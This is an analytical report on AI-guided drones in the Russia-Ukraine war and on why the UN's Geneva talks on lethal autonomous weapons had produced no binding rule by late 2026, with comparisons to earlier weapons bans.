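In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, according to CSIS. That was roughly one in 200 of the approximately two million drones it built that year. The TFL-1 has spread widely since then. Інше ТВ's *Українські FPV-дрони отримали ШІ-наведення* (2025), citing a report in Le Monde, said that about 20 brigades used it in November 2025. In December 2026, Tech.eu's *Fourth Law and Odd Systems merge as Ukraine's defencetech sector scales internationally* (2026) reported the company's claim that more than 70 military units used it. A unit can be smaller than a brigade, so the two figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate. The company also says its AI and cameras fly on hundreds of thousands of drones, but that total seems to include drones that carry only its thermal cameras.

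Foreign suppliers have entered the same market. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that Auterion, an American-German company, would send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million. That is roughly $1,500 a kit, many times the price of a TFL-1, though an Auterion kit includes a more capable flight computer. Swarmer, a Ukrainian company, sells software that coordinates several drones. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used it in combat more than 100 times, usually with three drones. People set the target, and the software determines details such as which drone strikes first.

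Russia's cheapest widely used counterpart is the Molniya, a fixed-wing drone of foam and plywood that volunteers first built in garages. The operator marks a target, and the software then follows whatever moving, high-contrast object it locked on to, but it cannot tell a tank from a van. According to Bondar, all the mass-produced versions now carry some basic AI.

| System | Price | Reported scale | Who selects the target | Source |
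|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFL-1 (Ukraine) | $50–100 per module | About 20 brigades in November 2025; maker claims more than 70 units in December 2026 | Pilot | Інше ТВ; Tech.eu |
| Molniya (Russia) | About $300 at first; about $5,000 with better optics and a satellite link | About 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 in September 2025 | Operator | Bondar |
| Lancet loitering munition (Russia) | About $50,000 | About 400 launches in September 2025 | Operator | Bondar |
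| V2U (Russia) | Unknown | Unknown | Probably the software | Bondar |

### Claimed hit rates and combat results

Most published hit rates come from people who make or use these systems. Bondar's interviewees credited autonomous navigation with raising success from 10–20% to 70–80%. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, says it rose from 30–50% to around 80%. The final rates are similar, but Kirichenko's improvement is much smaller because the starting figure is close to what skilled pilots achieve. The Fourth Law claims that the TFL-1 makes missions two to four times as successful, but 24 Канал noted that the developers had published no details of how they tested this.

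Results from users vary more. One Ukrainian unit told Le Monde that its first ten test launches all hit. A pilot in another unit, the 412th Nemesis brigade, said that about half of 20 combat launches succeeded. With so few launches, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. That range overlaps with the success rates of skilled pilots flying by hand, though the brigade may have used the module on harder targets.

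Even a modest improvement would justify the purchase. The cost of a hit is the price of a drone divided by the hit rate:

cost per hit = price / hit rate

If a $1,000 drone hits its target 15% of the time, each hit costs about $6,700. If a $100 terminal guidance module raised the hit rate to 50%, the cost per hit would fall to $2,200. The module would break even at a hit rate of just 16.5%, so an army short of money has good reason to buy it before anyone has proved the makers' claims.

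The military case for autonomous drones rests on more than money. Russia has far more soldiers, and Ukrainian commanders want machines to replace people in direct combat. Learning to fly an FPV drone well takes many hours, while CSIS reports that soldiers can learn the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day. Software also doesn't tire, and it can correct a drone's course faster than a pilot with delayed video. These advantages don't show that drones win wars, and an August 2026 article in War Room, the Army War College's online journal, argues that the use of small drones in Ukraine discredits the claim that they are revolutionary. But a weapon can spread quickly without being revolutionary if it is cheap and the enemy has it.

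### Where the software goes wrong

A drone with terminal guidance usually reaches a tank or a trench, but it may miss the tank's weak point. Fog, rain, snow and darkness degrade the camera image, and the software makes more errors in dense streets. An engineer in the Nemesis brigade said that recognising people reliably would take better cameras than the module had.

Both armies also use decoys, such as inflatable tanks. CSIS lists decoys among the main obstacles to target recognition, but also reports that AI has spotted some that fool the human eye. Both findings can hold for a while, because engineers retrain the software on each new kind of decoy and the enemy then changes its decoys. This contest was continuing in October 2026, when LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) discussed what decoys can achieve against AI guidance.

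When a pilot chooses the target, many of these errors only waste a drone, but when a drone searches an area itself, they determine who gets attacked. As with Patriot's alarms, even a low error rate is dangerous when real targets are rare. In a zone with one enemy armoured vehicle and 50 civilian cars, a detector that mistakes 2% of the cars for armour will produce one false match on average and at most one correct match. Raising the detector's threshold for a match removes some false matches but misses more real targets, and a commander under pressure may prefer to lower it, as officers said the Israeli army did with Lavender.

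### Evidence of drones that select their own targets

When Bondar's first report came out in 2025, Nover's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* reported her view that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield. But in April 2026 she concluded that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone in combat. The drone, the V2U, carries a warhead of up to three kilograms and flies 40 to 60 kilometres.

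Bondar's case rests largely on Ukrainian examinations of captured drones. V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile phone network modems, through which an operator could reach them. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of communication. They carried a powerful Nvidia computer, which reportedly ran YOLOv5, a freely available object detector. Bondar also cites a reported incident in May 2025, when seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked.

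"Likely" seems about right, because the evidence is mixed. A drone without a radio could not be stopped after launch, but it could also have been flying to fixed coordinates. The computer and the detector show that a V2U could pick out objects for itself. The best evidence that it selected targets is its behaviour in May, but drones captured in the following two months still had modems, so an operator may have redirected the group. Bondar herself treats it as an inference that the drones coordinate by reading markings on each other's wings.

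Much of the evidence also comes from Ukraine, which benefits if the world sees Russian weapons as out of control. AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a study with the Molfar Intelligence Institute, cites Ukrainian intelligence for its claim that Russia now has drones and cruise missiles that can find and choose targets. Still, Ukrainian specialists do not accept every such claim. A Lancet operator described an AI feature that takes over in the final approach, and the manufacturer advertised a hit on a fast naval drone. The specialists watched the footage and told Bondar's team that a person had probably steered the munition all the way to the target.

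The evidence from an older case in Libya is weaker. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had helped to hunt retreating fighters in 2020, and described them as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not show that anyone had used the drones in that mode, or identify a person whom a Kargu-2 killed without an operator's command, though many newspapers treated the case as the first attack by a killer robot. The manufacturer, STM, said that the drone cannot attack unless an operator presses a button.

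Ukraine is working towards the same capability. Mykhailo Fedorov, then its minister for digital transformation, told the Guardian in 2025, "We strive for full autonomy." One manufacturer, ZIR System, has been developing software that could find and attack targets in a specified zone without communication. As of December 2026, another manufacturer, The Fourth Law, still described its full-autonomy modules as being in testing. NPR reported in October that President Zelenskyy expected AI might lead battlefield decisions as soon as the following year, which suggests he did not think it was doing so yet.

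In late 2026, both sides regularly used terminal guidance, but there was little evidence that either regularly used drones that search for their own targets. Activists at the Geneva talks in November gave a similar account, saying that drones able to strike independently had been deployed in select instances but not widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story. Campaigners for a ban have good reason to stress how far the technology has spread, so their caution gives this account some credibility. These assessments don't cover older weapons that home in on radars, or air defences in automatic mode, which armies have had for decades.

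### How an update can remove the human step

On a drone with terminal guidance, the software locks on when the pilot flips a switch. To make the drone select its own targets, a programmer changes that condition so the software locks on when the detector finds an object of a listed class with a high enough score. The airframe, motors, warhead, camera and tracker can stay the same.

The Fourth Law's published plans show how close terminal guidance is to automatic target recognition. Terminal guidance is the first of five stages, and the company has been testing a later one in which neural networks find the targets. Azhnyuk said that this recognition software runs on very cheap hardware. The TFL-1 described by Le Monde already had a mode with a second neural network for attacking vehicles. The company hopes that once the recognition software works with automatic navigation and bombing, a pilot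 will only have to launch the drone and mark a point on a map.

A software update can't give a poor camera the resolution to recognise people, and without better training data it can't make a detector with many false matches into a good one. Navigation without satellites is a separate problem, since the drone must first reach the right area. These limits affect how well an autonomous drone would work, but an army that tolerates misses and false matches could switch the function on anyway.

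CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that states should treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Legal weapon reviews therefore have to cover the software as well as the drone. If lawyers approve a drone on the assumption that a pilot chooses each target, their approval doesn't cover an update the next month that lets the software choose.

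Outsiders would also struggle to detect such a change. The V2U's designers removed a part, and Ukrainian engineers noticed its absence when they opened captured drones. A new condition in the code would leave the hardware unchanged, and Ukrainian companies encrypt their software so that Russia cannot copy it from a captured drone.

### Measuring the speed of development

The Fourth Law was founded in 2023, and at most 27 months later, by March 2025, its module was in serial production and on the front line. Fitting the finished module to a new drone takes much less time. The Fourth Law and TAF Industries, a Ukrainian drone maker, began work on the Kolibri 10 Advance in the spring of 2026, and the drone had official approval for state purchase by 20 July, two to five months later. The Fourth Law says its software improvements reach the front in months, and sometimes in weeks.

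The Russian record is similar. The Molniya was first reported in combat in May 2024, and 16 months later Russia was launching about 2,200 Molniya-2s a month. Russia removed the modem from the V2U within roughly four months, so no one could intervene after launch. Outsiders learned of the change only because Ukraine recovered the wreckage.

In November 2026, states at the Geneva talks gave themselves until 2028 to work on a possible agreement. The V2U's designers needed only four months to remove the drone's last link to an operator, so rules that specify a type of radio or computer would probably be out of date before delegates finished the text. A rule about who selects the target would still apply to newer drones, though it would be much harder to check.

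## The Geneva expert talks since 2014, and why they have produced no binding rule

Any group of states could in principle agree on a rule about who selects targets, but the largest military powers have insisted on discussing autonomous weapons only within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where talks have taken place every year since 2014. By the end of 2026 these talks had created no new legal obligations for states, only eleven guiding principles, a set of elements for a possible agreement, and a decision to continue until 2028.

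### How the CCW makes law

The Convention sets out how states join and how they can add to the treaty, while separate protocols contain the restrictions on weapons. The first three protocols, adopted with the Convention in 1980, cover fragments undetectable by X-ray, mines and booby-traps, and incendiary weapons. States added Protocol IV, on blinding lasers, in 1995 and a stricter version of the mines protocol in 1996. In 2003 they added Protocol V, on unexploded munitions left after a war. A state must accept at least two protocols to join, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. A binding rule on autonomous weapons would probably become Protocol VI.

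The 128 member states usually meet for a few days every November. Every fifth year they hold a review conference instead, and Swissinfo described the one in November 2026 as a chance to open real negotiations. Either kind of meeting can set up a group of experts, give it a mandate (a written task with an end date) and decide what to do with its report, but the group cannot make law.

States make all these decisions by consensus. Instead of holding a vote, the chair asks whether any delegation objects to a text, and the text passes if none does. A single state can therefore block a text, though a state that dislikes it can also stay silent and let it through. The agenda and the experts' mandate require consensus, as does a finished protocol, so an opponent has several chances to block a binding rule before anyone has drafted it.

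Article 8 of the Convention offers a way round some of these obstacles. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, explains that any member can propose a new protocol in writing. The UN Secretary-General then asks the other members for their views, and if a majority (now at least 65 states) agrees, he convenes a negotiating conference open to every country. No single state can prevent the conference from starting. But under the same article, the conference must adopt a protocol in the same way as the Convention, which states adopted by consensus in 1980, so an opponent that attended could probably still block the result.

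### The talks from 2014 to 2026

The first three meetings were informal, and nobody expected them to produce an agreement. According to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025), the Fifth Review Conference created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which any member state may join, in December 2016, and later meetings have renewed its mandate. The table gives the number of weekdays between the published opening and closing dates of each session.

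| Year | Forum | Formal days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Informal meeting | 4 | Exchange of views |
| 2015 | Informal meeting | 5 | Exchange of views |
| 2016 | Informal meeting | 5 | Review conference creates the GGE |
| 2017 | GGE | 5 | First session, after a shortage of funds forces the cancellation of another |
| 2018 | GGE | 10 | Draft principles |
| 2019 | GGE | 7 | Eleven guiding principles |
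| 2020 | GGE | 5 | One session during the pandemic |
| 2021 | GGE | 20 | Review conference does not open negotiations |
| 2022 | GGE | 10 | Short report |
| 2023 | GGE | 10 | New three-year mandate |
| 2024 | GGE | 10 | Chair introduces a working draft |
| 2025 | GGE | 10 | Revised draft |
| 2026 | GGE | 10 | Set of elements; review conference extends the talks to 2028 |

That makes 111 days in thirteen years, or eight to nine a year. The 2019 principles affirm that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. They are political statements and don't specify what a person has to know or be able to stop.

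The December 2021 conference was the first real test of whether states would go further. The ICRC and several campaign groups wanted it to open treaty negotiations, but states agreed only to continue discussions, as Al Arabiya reported in *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021). Klare (2022) reached the same conclusion in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* for the Arms Control Association, and Amnesty International UK named Russia and the United States as the main opponents. Under its next mandate, the GGE was to consider proposals and "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures".

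In 2023 member states gave the GGE a new task, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Delegations could now write down what an agreement might contain before settling whether it would be a treaty. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024 to 2026, described its work to a preparatory meeting in September 2026. The automatic transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, records that the GGE had 30 formal days, ten in each year, and that he also held many informal consultations. A UN meeting day normally has six hours of debate, so an equal split among the 128 member states would have given each about 84 minutes over the three years.

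The annual meeting of November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, while those of 2023 and 2024 had each lasted three days. Its president, Arthur Sewankambo Kafeero of Uganda, said he had accepted the nomination on the understanding that the meeting would be shortened. Delegations skipped the general debate, adopted the report, and set the dates of the 2026 sessions and the review conference. The GGE kept all its meeting days, but member states gave up their last annual debate before the mandate ran out.

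By March 2026 the chair was telling reporters that progress was urgently needed (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, Reuters). On 4 September, the last day of its last session, the GGE adopted the set of elements by consensus. The text covers human judgement and control in general terms. Austria welcomed it but complained that a few delegations had introduced major changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs.

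### The Seventh Review Conference, 16 to 21 November 2026

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it start negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control (*Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, Associated Press in the Los Angeles Times, 2026). They had reason to hope for support, since 163 states had voted for negotiations at the UN General Assembly in October.

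The conference opened on a Monday and stopped before noon. Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society organisations, take part in the debate, and states could not adopt an agenda until they settled the dispute. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* describes six hours of consultations that failed to resolve it. The day before, Løvold (2026) had reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats expected the objection. Delegations continued informally behind closed doors, without the observers. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, later regretted that the dispute had also kept the conference from reviewing how states carry out the existing treaty.

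On the same day, NPR reports, the United States proposed spending five years on optional guidelines. Other delegations were already discussing a binding protocol by 2028. That proposal changed over the week, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). He writes that it began with clear majority support and that about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

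| Time | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate | A legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Negotiate, or "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
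| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | Elaborate by consensus | An instrument |

Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. Part of his account rests on what delegates said in the corridors, including the story that Russia's head of delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. But the dispute over the word is well documented. Julien Thoni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, told reporters that some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. The same report says the delegations agreed on "develop" instead, probably a translation of the French *élaborer*. Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report, also says that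 Russia's opposition weakened the outcome.

Anews reports that, under the decision, the GGE will develop an instrument over two years and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Nakamitsu and Thoni both called this a significant achievement. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. A diplomat from a country that wanted such rules told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

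Losing the word "negotiate" perhaps hurt the treaty's supporters less than the headlines suggested. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted that convention in 2024. An "instrument" has also become a treaty within the CCW itself. In December 2002 its members agreed to negotiate "an instrument" on unexploded munitions, and a year later they adopted it as Protocol V. Losing the reference to prohibitions and restrictions probably hurt the supporters more, because without it a state can argue in 2028 that a list of good practices fulfils the mandate.

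The 2026 mandate still goes further than the earlier ones. In 2021 states told the GGE to work on possible measures, in 2023 on elements of an instrument, and in 2026 on the instrument itself. The talks are moving towards a treaty, but this change in the mandate took about five years.

### Where the main states stand

In September, Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It accepts that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wants each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. The United States praised the September text and asked for a mandate of several years, with more sessions and subgroups for legal and technical questions. It mainly wanted to clarify how existing law applies. Israel opposes binding rules, according to Reuters, and voted with Russia and the United States against the October resolution.

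China's position has been less clear. In September it supported developing rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone, but in October it abstained. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher quoted in The Straits Times, calls this a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". India wanted the GGE to have enough time to keep deliberating. It warned against stigmatising new technology and against parallel rules made elsewhere, and noted that states face different security conditions. Reports by Reuters, NPR and Løvold do not list Ukraine among the opponents of binding rules. That is weak evidence that it supports them, since a Ukrainian minister has said the country strives for full autonomy in its drones.

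Resistance to binding rules extended beyond Russia and the United States. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey also resisted them (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). France wanted a hybrid document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a protocol. Consensus helps such states keep a low profile, because when Russia is certain to object, a government with milder doubts never has to block anything itself.

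### Which cause of delay matters most

Diplomats and campaigners give several reasons for the delay, and some can be tested against the record. Delegations spent years disagreeing about what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system, but that disagreement can't explain the latest refusal to negotiate. In September 2026 they agreed on a description, which the United States said had "long eluded" them. If the missing definition had been the main obstacle, they should have been able to start negotiations in November.

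Lack of meeting time is a better explanation, up to a point. The September text left questions open that delegates cannot settle in a few minutes each, such as whether a state must review a weapon again after modifying it. But more days help only when governments have told their delegates to reach agreement. The GGE had 20 days in 2021, twice the usual number, and the review conference that followed still failed to open negotiations. Austria's complaint about the final week in 2026 also suggests that extra days would have been of limited use. Delegations had been revising the draft for two years when a few demanded fundamental changes.

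When a mandate expires, the talks end unless every state agrees to a new one. Governments that want a treaty would then lose their only negotiation with the major powers, so opponents, who would lose little, can demand concessions in return for letting the talks continue. This seems to be what happened on the last night. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions because they were afraid of leaving with nothing. In September, Panama had tried to escape this weak position. It questioned whether a GGE that repeated the same discussions was worth its cost, and proposed at most five days of meetings a year if states only renewed the old mandate. It also suggested looking at Article 8.

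The CCW decides by consensus, so a minority of its members has been able to block binding rules for everyone. Reuters reports that around 100 countries supported adopting such rules soon. Two-thirds of the 128 members is 86, so under an ordinary two-thirds voting rule the conference would probably have opened negotiations. CCW members have reached agreement faster under the same consensus rule. They set up an expert group on unexploded munitions in December 2001 and adopted Protocol V in November 2003, less than two years later. That subject was easier because clearing up after a war doesn't require armies to give up any weapons, and the major powers were willing to reach a deal.

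The main cause is therefore that military powers are unwilling to accept a binding rule, and the consensus requirement lets them block one for everyone else. A different voting rule would have given supporters a treaty, but not one that bound Russia, the United States or Israel, since a protocol binds only the states that accept it. Extra meeting days, longer mandates and agreed definitions would have helped if the states had wanted the same result.

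### Does existing law suffice?

Nearly every state accepts that international humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. That law includes the rules on attacks and, for states that have joined the First Additional Protocol, the duty to review new weapons. Russia argues from this that a new treaty would either repeat these rules, which seems unnecessary, or go beyond them and forbid weapons that an army could use lawfully.

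Austria replied at the September meeting that states need legal clarity about how to interpret the general rules, because "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" would risk undermining the law. Lawyers disagree, for example, over whether an attack begins at launch or at detection. Two armies could therefore require very different things of officers in the same situation, and both could sincerely claim to obey the rule on precautions. A treaty could clarify existing law by settling this question, without adding any new prohibition.

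The United States concedes part of this. It said that the GGE needed more time to elaborate how the existing rules apply and when states should review modified systems. If the answers were already clear, the group would not need several more years to work them out. The United States disagrees with Austria over whether the answers should be binding. Optional guidelines could bring national practice closer together and would be easier to revise as technology changes. But a government under pressure in a war can drop a guideline without breaking a promise.

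Russia's view leaves a larger gap. If every state decides for itself what human control requires, one army can require a person to decide on each target while another counts loading a target list as control, and nobody could accuse the second of having too little. Russia's legal argument alone also doesn't easily explain its objection to the words "prohibitions and restrictions". If some autonomous weapons are already unlawful, writing that down removes no lawful option. Russia may fear that negotiators would go beyond existing law.

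The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Existing law arguably covers much of the first category, because an attacker has to be able to limit a weapon's effects. The second prohibition would be new. A machine that reliably recognised enemy soldiers, and also noticed when one was wounded or surrendering, might comply with the present rules. The ICRC would still forbid it, because its legal adviser Georgia Hinds regards letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions as morally unacceptable, however good the technology becomes. Existing law may therefore be enough for someone who wants only to protect civilians and trusts armies to apply it, but it cannot be enough for someone who thinks a machine should never select a person to kill.

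Hinds also told NPR that the commander remains responsible and that nobody can hold a machine accountable. Russia and the United States would not dispute this as a matter of law. The difficulty comes when a court has to decide whether a commander who followed the instructions and could not foresee the strike was at fault. If she was not, she remains responsible in name only, and nobody answers for the deaths. Clear duties before launch, such as limits on area and time, would give a court a standard for judging her conduct.

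### Could autonomy reduce harm?

Russia told the September meeting that autonomous weapons had big advantages and could significantly reduce harm in war. The United States gave more concrete examples in a 2018 working paper for the GGE. A munition can disarm itself if it finds no target, so that it doesn't lie live in a field for children to pick up. Software can help a commander see where civilians are. A robot can wait for a better view when a frightened soldier would shoot, since no one dies if the robot is destroyed. On this view, a treaty written too early would forbid weapons that might save lives.

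These are good reasons against banning all autonomy, but few of them count against what the ICRC proposes. Its two prohibitions would not rule out self-disarming munitions or air defences that shoot at missiles, the task where automation has the best record. The argument is more serious for weapons that target people. If trials showed that such a machine killed fewer civilians than soldiers do in the same conditions, following the ICRC's ethical rule would mean more civilian deaths. Supporters of the rule would have to say that humans must still make some decisions even if more civilians die, and anyone who judges weapons only by how many civilians they kill would disagree.

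There is little public evidence from trials of that kind, so the claimed reduction in harm is still a forecast. The ICRC warns that autonomous weapons can behave unpredictably, so even a good average result in such a trial would not rule out a rare and very large mistake.

### Would rivals cheat?

Defence ministries have a third worry, about enemies rather than law. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* quotes the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, as saying that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma". In this problem from game theory, each of two rivals is better off arming whatever the other does, so both arm, even though both would prefer shared restraint to an arms race.

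The dilemma weakens if the two deal with each other for years and can notice cheating. Suppose a cheater gains an advantage *a* in every month before others find out, and after that both sides arm and the cheater loses *c* a month compared with continued restraint. If others need *m* months to find out and the agreement would otherwise have lasted *T* months, cheating pays when

a × m > c × (T − m)

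If *a* and *c* are equal, a government gains from cheating on a ten-year agreement only if the cheating stays hidden for more than five years. This calculation leaves out a great deal, above all the possibility of a war in which a few months' advantage could be decisive. But it shows why the argument is as much about inspection as about trust. A software update that lets a drone choose its own targets leaves no mark on the airframe, so *m* could be large, and governments have reason to fear cheating.

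The worry applies less to the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons, because commanders gain little from weapons whose effects they cannot predict and would lose little by renouncing them even if an enemy did not. It applies more to the proposed ban on weapons that target people, because giving up weapons that can attack soldiers would be a greater loss, especially for a country as short of troops as Ukraine. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, warned that criminals and non-state actors can buy or build autonomous weapons. She meant this as a reason to agree on a treaty quickly, but sceptics can also use it to argue against one, because such groups do not sign treaties. Rules could still require governments to control what companies sell to these groups.

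### The earliest date for a binding rule

Even if the GGE finishes on time and recommends a protocol, and the member states adopt it in November 2028, it would not bind anyone yet. A CCW protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have accepted it, and past protocols entered into force about three years after adoption.

| Protocol | Adopted | In force | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
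| IV, blinding lasers | 13 October 1995 | 30 July 1998 | 33.5 |
| II as amended, mines | 3 May 1996 | 3 December 1998 | 31 |
| V, explosive remnants of war | 28 November 2003 | 12 November 2006 | 35.5 |

Adding 31 to 36 months to mid-November 2028 puts the protocol's entry into force between June and November 2031. But it would be in force by May 2030 if twenty of the roughly 100 states that want binding rules ratified it within a year.

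A delay is easier to imagine. The 2028 meeting might use the GGE's work only as the basis for formal negotiations. If those took two years, the same calculation would give a date in the second half of 2033. If states put off the decision until the next review conference, due in 2031, the date would be 2034.

Even these dates apply only to states that join early. The United States accepted Protocols IV and V on the same day in January 2009, more than thirteen years after Protocol IV was adopted and five years after Protocol V was. If a protocol on autonomous weapons were adopted in November 2028, the United States would, with similar delays, accept it between 2034 and 2042.

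## Weapons treaties that were agreed faster: blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions

States have banned other weapons much faster than they have moved on autonomous weapons. In October 1995 the members of the CCW, under the same consensus rule, prohibited lasers designed to blind people. They could not agree to ban anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them, or cluster munitions, which open in the air and scatter small explosives over a wide area. Governments that wanted those bans negotiated them elsewhere. The table counts the time from when governments opened the process that produced each text.

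| Treaty | Political launch | Adopted | Months | Forum and decision rule | Military powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons | Government experts start preparing changes to the CCW, February 1994 | 13 October 1995 | About 20 | CCW; consensus | Britain, China, France, India, Israel, Russia and the United States all joined |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Canada's invitation, 5 October 1996 | 18 September 1997 | 11.5 | Separate conferences; two-thirds vote if needed | Britain and France joined; the other five did not |
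| Convention on Cluster Munitions | Oslo declaration, 23 February 2007 | 30 May 2008 | 15 | Separate conferences; two-thirds vote if needed | Britain and France joined; the other five did not |

How long each ban took depends heavily on the starting point. Sweden and Switzerland raised blinding lasers at a Red Cross conference in 1986, nine years before the ban. Campaign groups formed an alliance against landmines in 1992 and another against cluster munitions in 2003, each about five years before the treaty. Campaigners took up autonomous weapons in 2013, so by this measure they have already waited longer than for any of the other bans. By the table's measure, the count arguably started only in November 2026, when states agreed to develop an instrument by 2028.

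### Why armies gave up blinding lasers

The laser protocol forbids states to use or transfer laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, but it does not forbid making them. It also still allows armies to use laser rangefinders, target designators and lasers against optical equipment, even if one of these blinds somebody by accident.

Few armies had much to lose from a ban on blinding lasers, because none depended on them. The US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser to attack enemy optics, and a Chinese company was advertising a blinding weapon. Weeks before the conference, the US defence secretary, William Perry, renounced lasers designed to blind. After that, no major power had a strong reason to veto a ban.

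Campaigners cite the protocol as proof that states can ban a weapon before it spreads. According to *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021), the political scientist Robert Trager said after the failed Geneva conference of 2021 that countries knew exactly what they were giving up when they banned mines and cluster munitions, whereas autonomous weapons had barely been used. The protocol weakens this argument, because states gave up blinding lasers with hardly any experience of them in battle. Uncertainty about a weapon need not prevent a ban if few armies expect much from it. Armies expect a great deal from autonomous drones, and they have better reasons to do so after five more years of war.

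### How the other two bans left Geneva

In May 1996 CCW states adopted stricter rules on landmines but no ban. That October Canada invited sympathetic governments to Ottawa, and on the last day its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them with an invitation to return within fourteen months to sign a treaty. Norway did something similar for cluster munitions after CCW states declined to open negotiations on a ban at their November 2006 review conference.

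The hosts also restricted who could take full part in each final conference. A government first had to endorse a declaration supporting the aim of the treaty, while others could attend as observers. This kept out states that wanted to prevent a ban, and neither conference needed to vote on its text. The United States did take part in the final mine negotiations in Oslo in September 1997. It asked for an exception for Korea and for permission to keep the anti-personnel mines that protect its anti-tank mines. The other governments refused, and it gave up its proposals. Without the veto it would have had in the CCW, it could only stay out of the treaty.

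Supporters of both bans could also point to victims. In the mid-1990s the ICRC estimated that mines killed or injured about 2,000 people a month. After Israel fired cluster munitions into southern Lebanon in 2006, the United Nations estimated that up to a million bomblets remained unexploded. Surgeons could recognise mine injuries, and clearance teams could recover devices that might otherwise have caused more.

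Victims of autonomous weapons are much harder to count, because a wound from a drone that chose its own target looks the same as a wound from one that a pilot steered. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) cites a UN report that attributes more than 80% of 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026 to drones, but that figure covers all drones, including semi-autonomous ones.

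The treaty on cluster munitions exempts some weapons partly because they are autonomous. A munition falls outside the ban if it contains fewer than ten submunitions, each weighs more than four kilograms, and each can detect and engage a single target, destroy itself electronically and deactivate itself if that fails. Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell, which the country kept after joining the treaty, meets these conditions. It releases two submunitions that scan the ground for armoured vehicles and fire at those they find, without a person choosing the target. The negotiators in 2008 considered this a safeguard for civilians, because a few aimed submunitions leave fewer unexploded remnants than hundreds of unaimed ones.

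Consensus alone therefore does not explain the delay over autonomous weapons. It blocked the bans on mines and cluster munitions, which several armies considered useful, but not the ban on blinding lasers, which no major army was determined to keep. Autonomous weapons are closer to mines and cluster munitions. Supporters of a strong treaty can also use the consensus rule to block a weak one. In November 2011 the United States, Russia and China were willing to accept a CCW protocol that would have restricted only some cluster munitions, but about 50 states rejected it as weaker than the convention they already had. They could let the talks fail because they would still have that convention. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons had no such treaty to fall back on in November 2026.

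### The price of going without the major powers

A treaty negotiated by willing states leaves the rest free to keep the weapon, and the Mine Ban Treaty has begun to lose members as a result. Burkhalter (2026), in *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?*, counts the withdrawals among several recent setbacks for humanitarian disarmament. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025, Finland in July and Poland in August. Each withdrawal took effect six months later. Lithuania had already left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025, the first state to do so.

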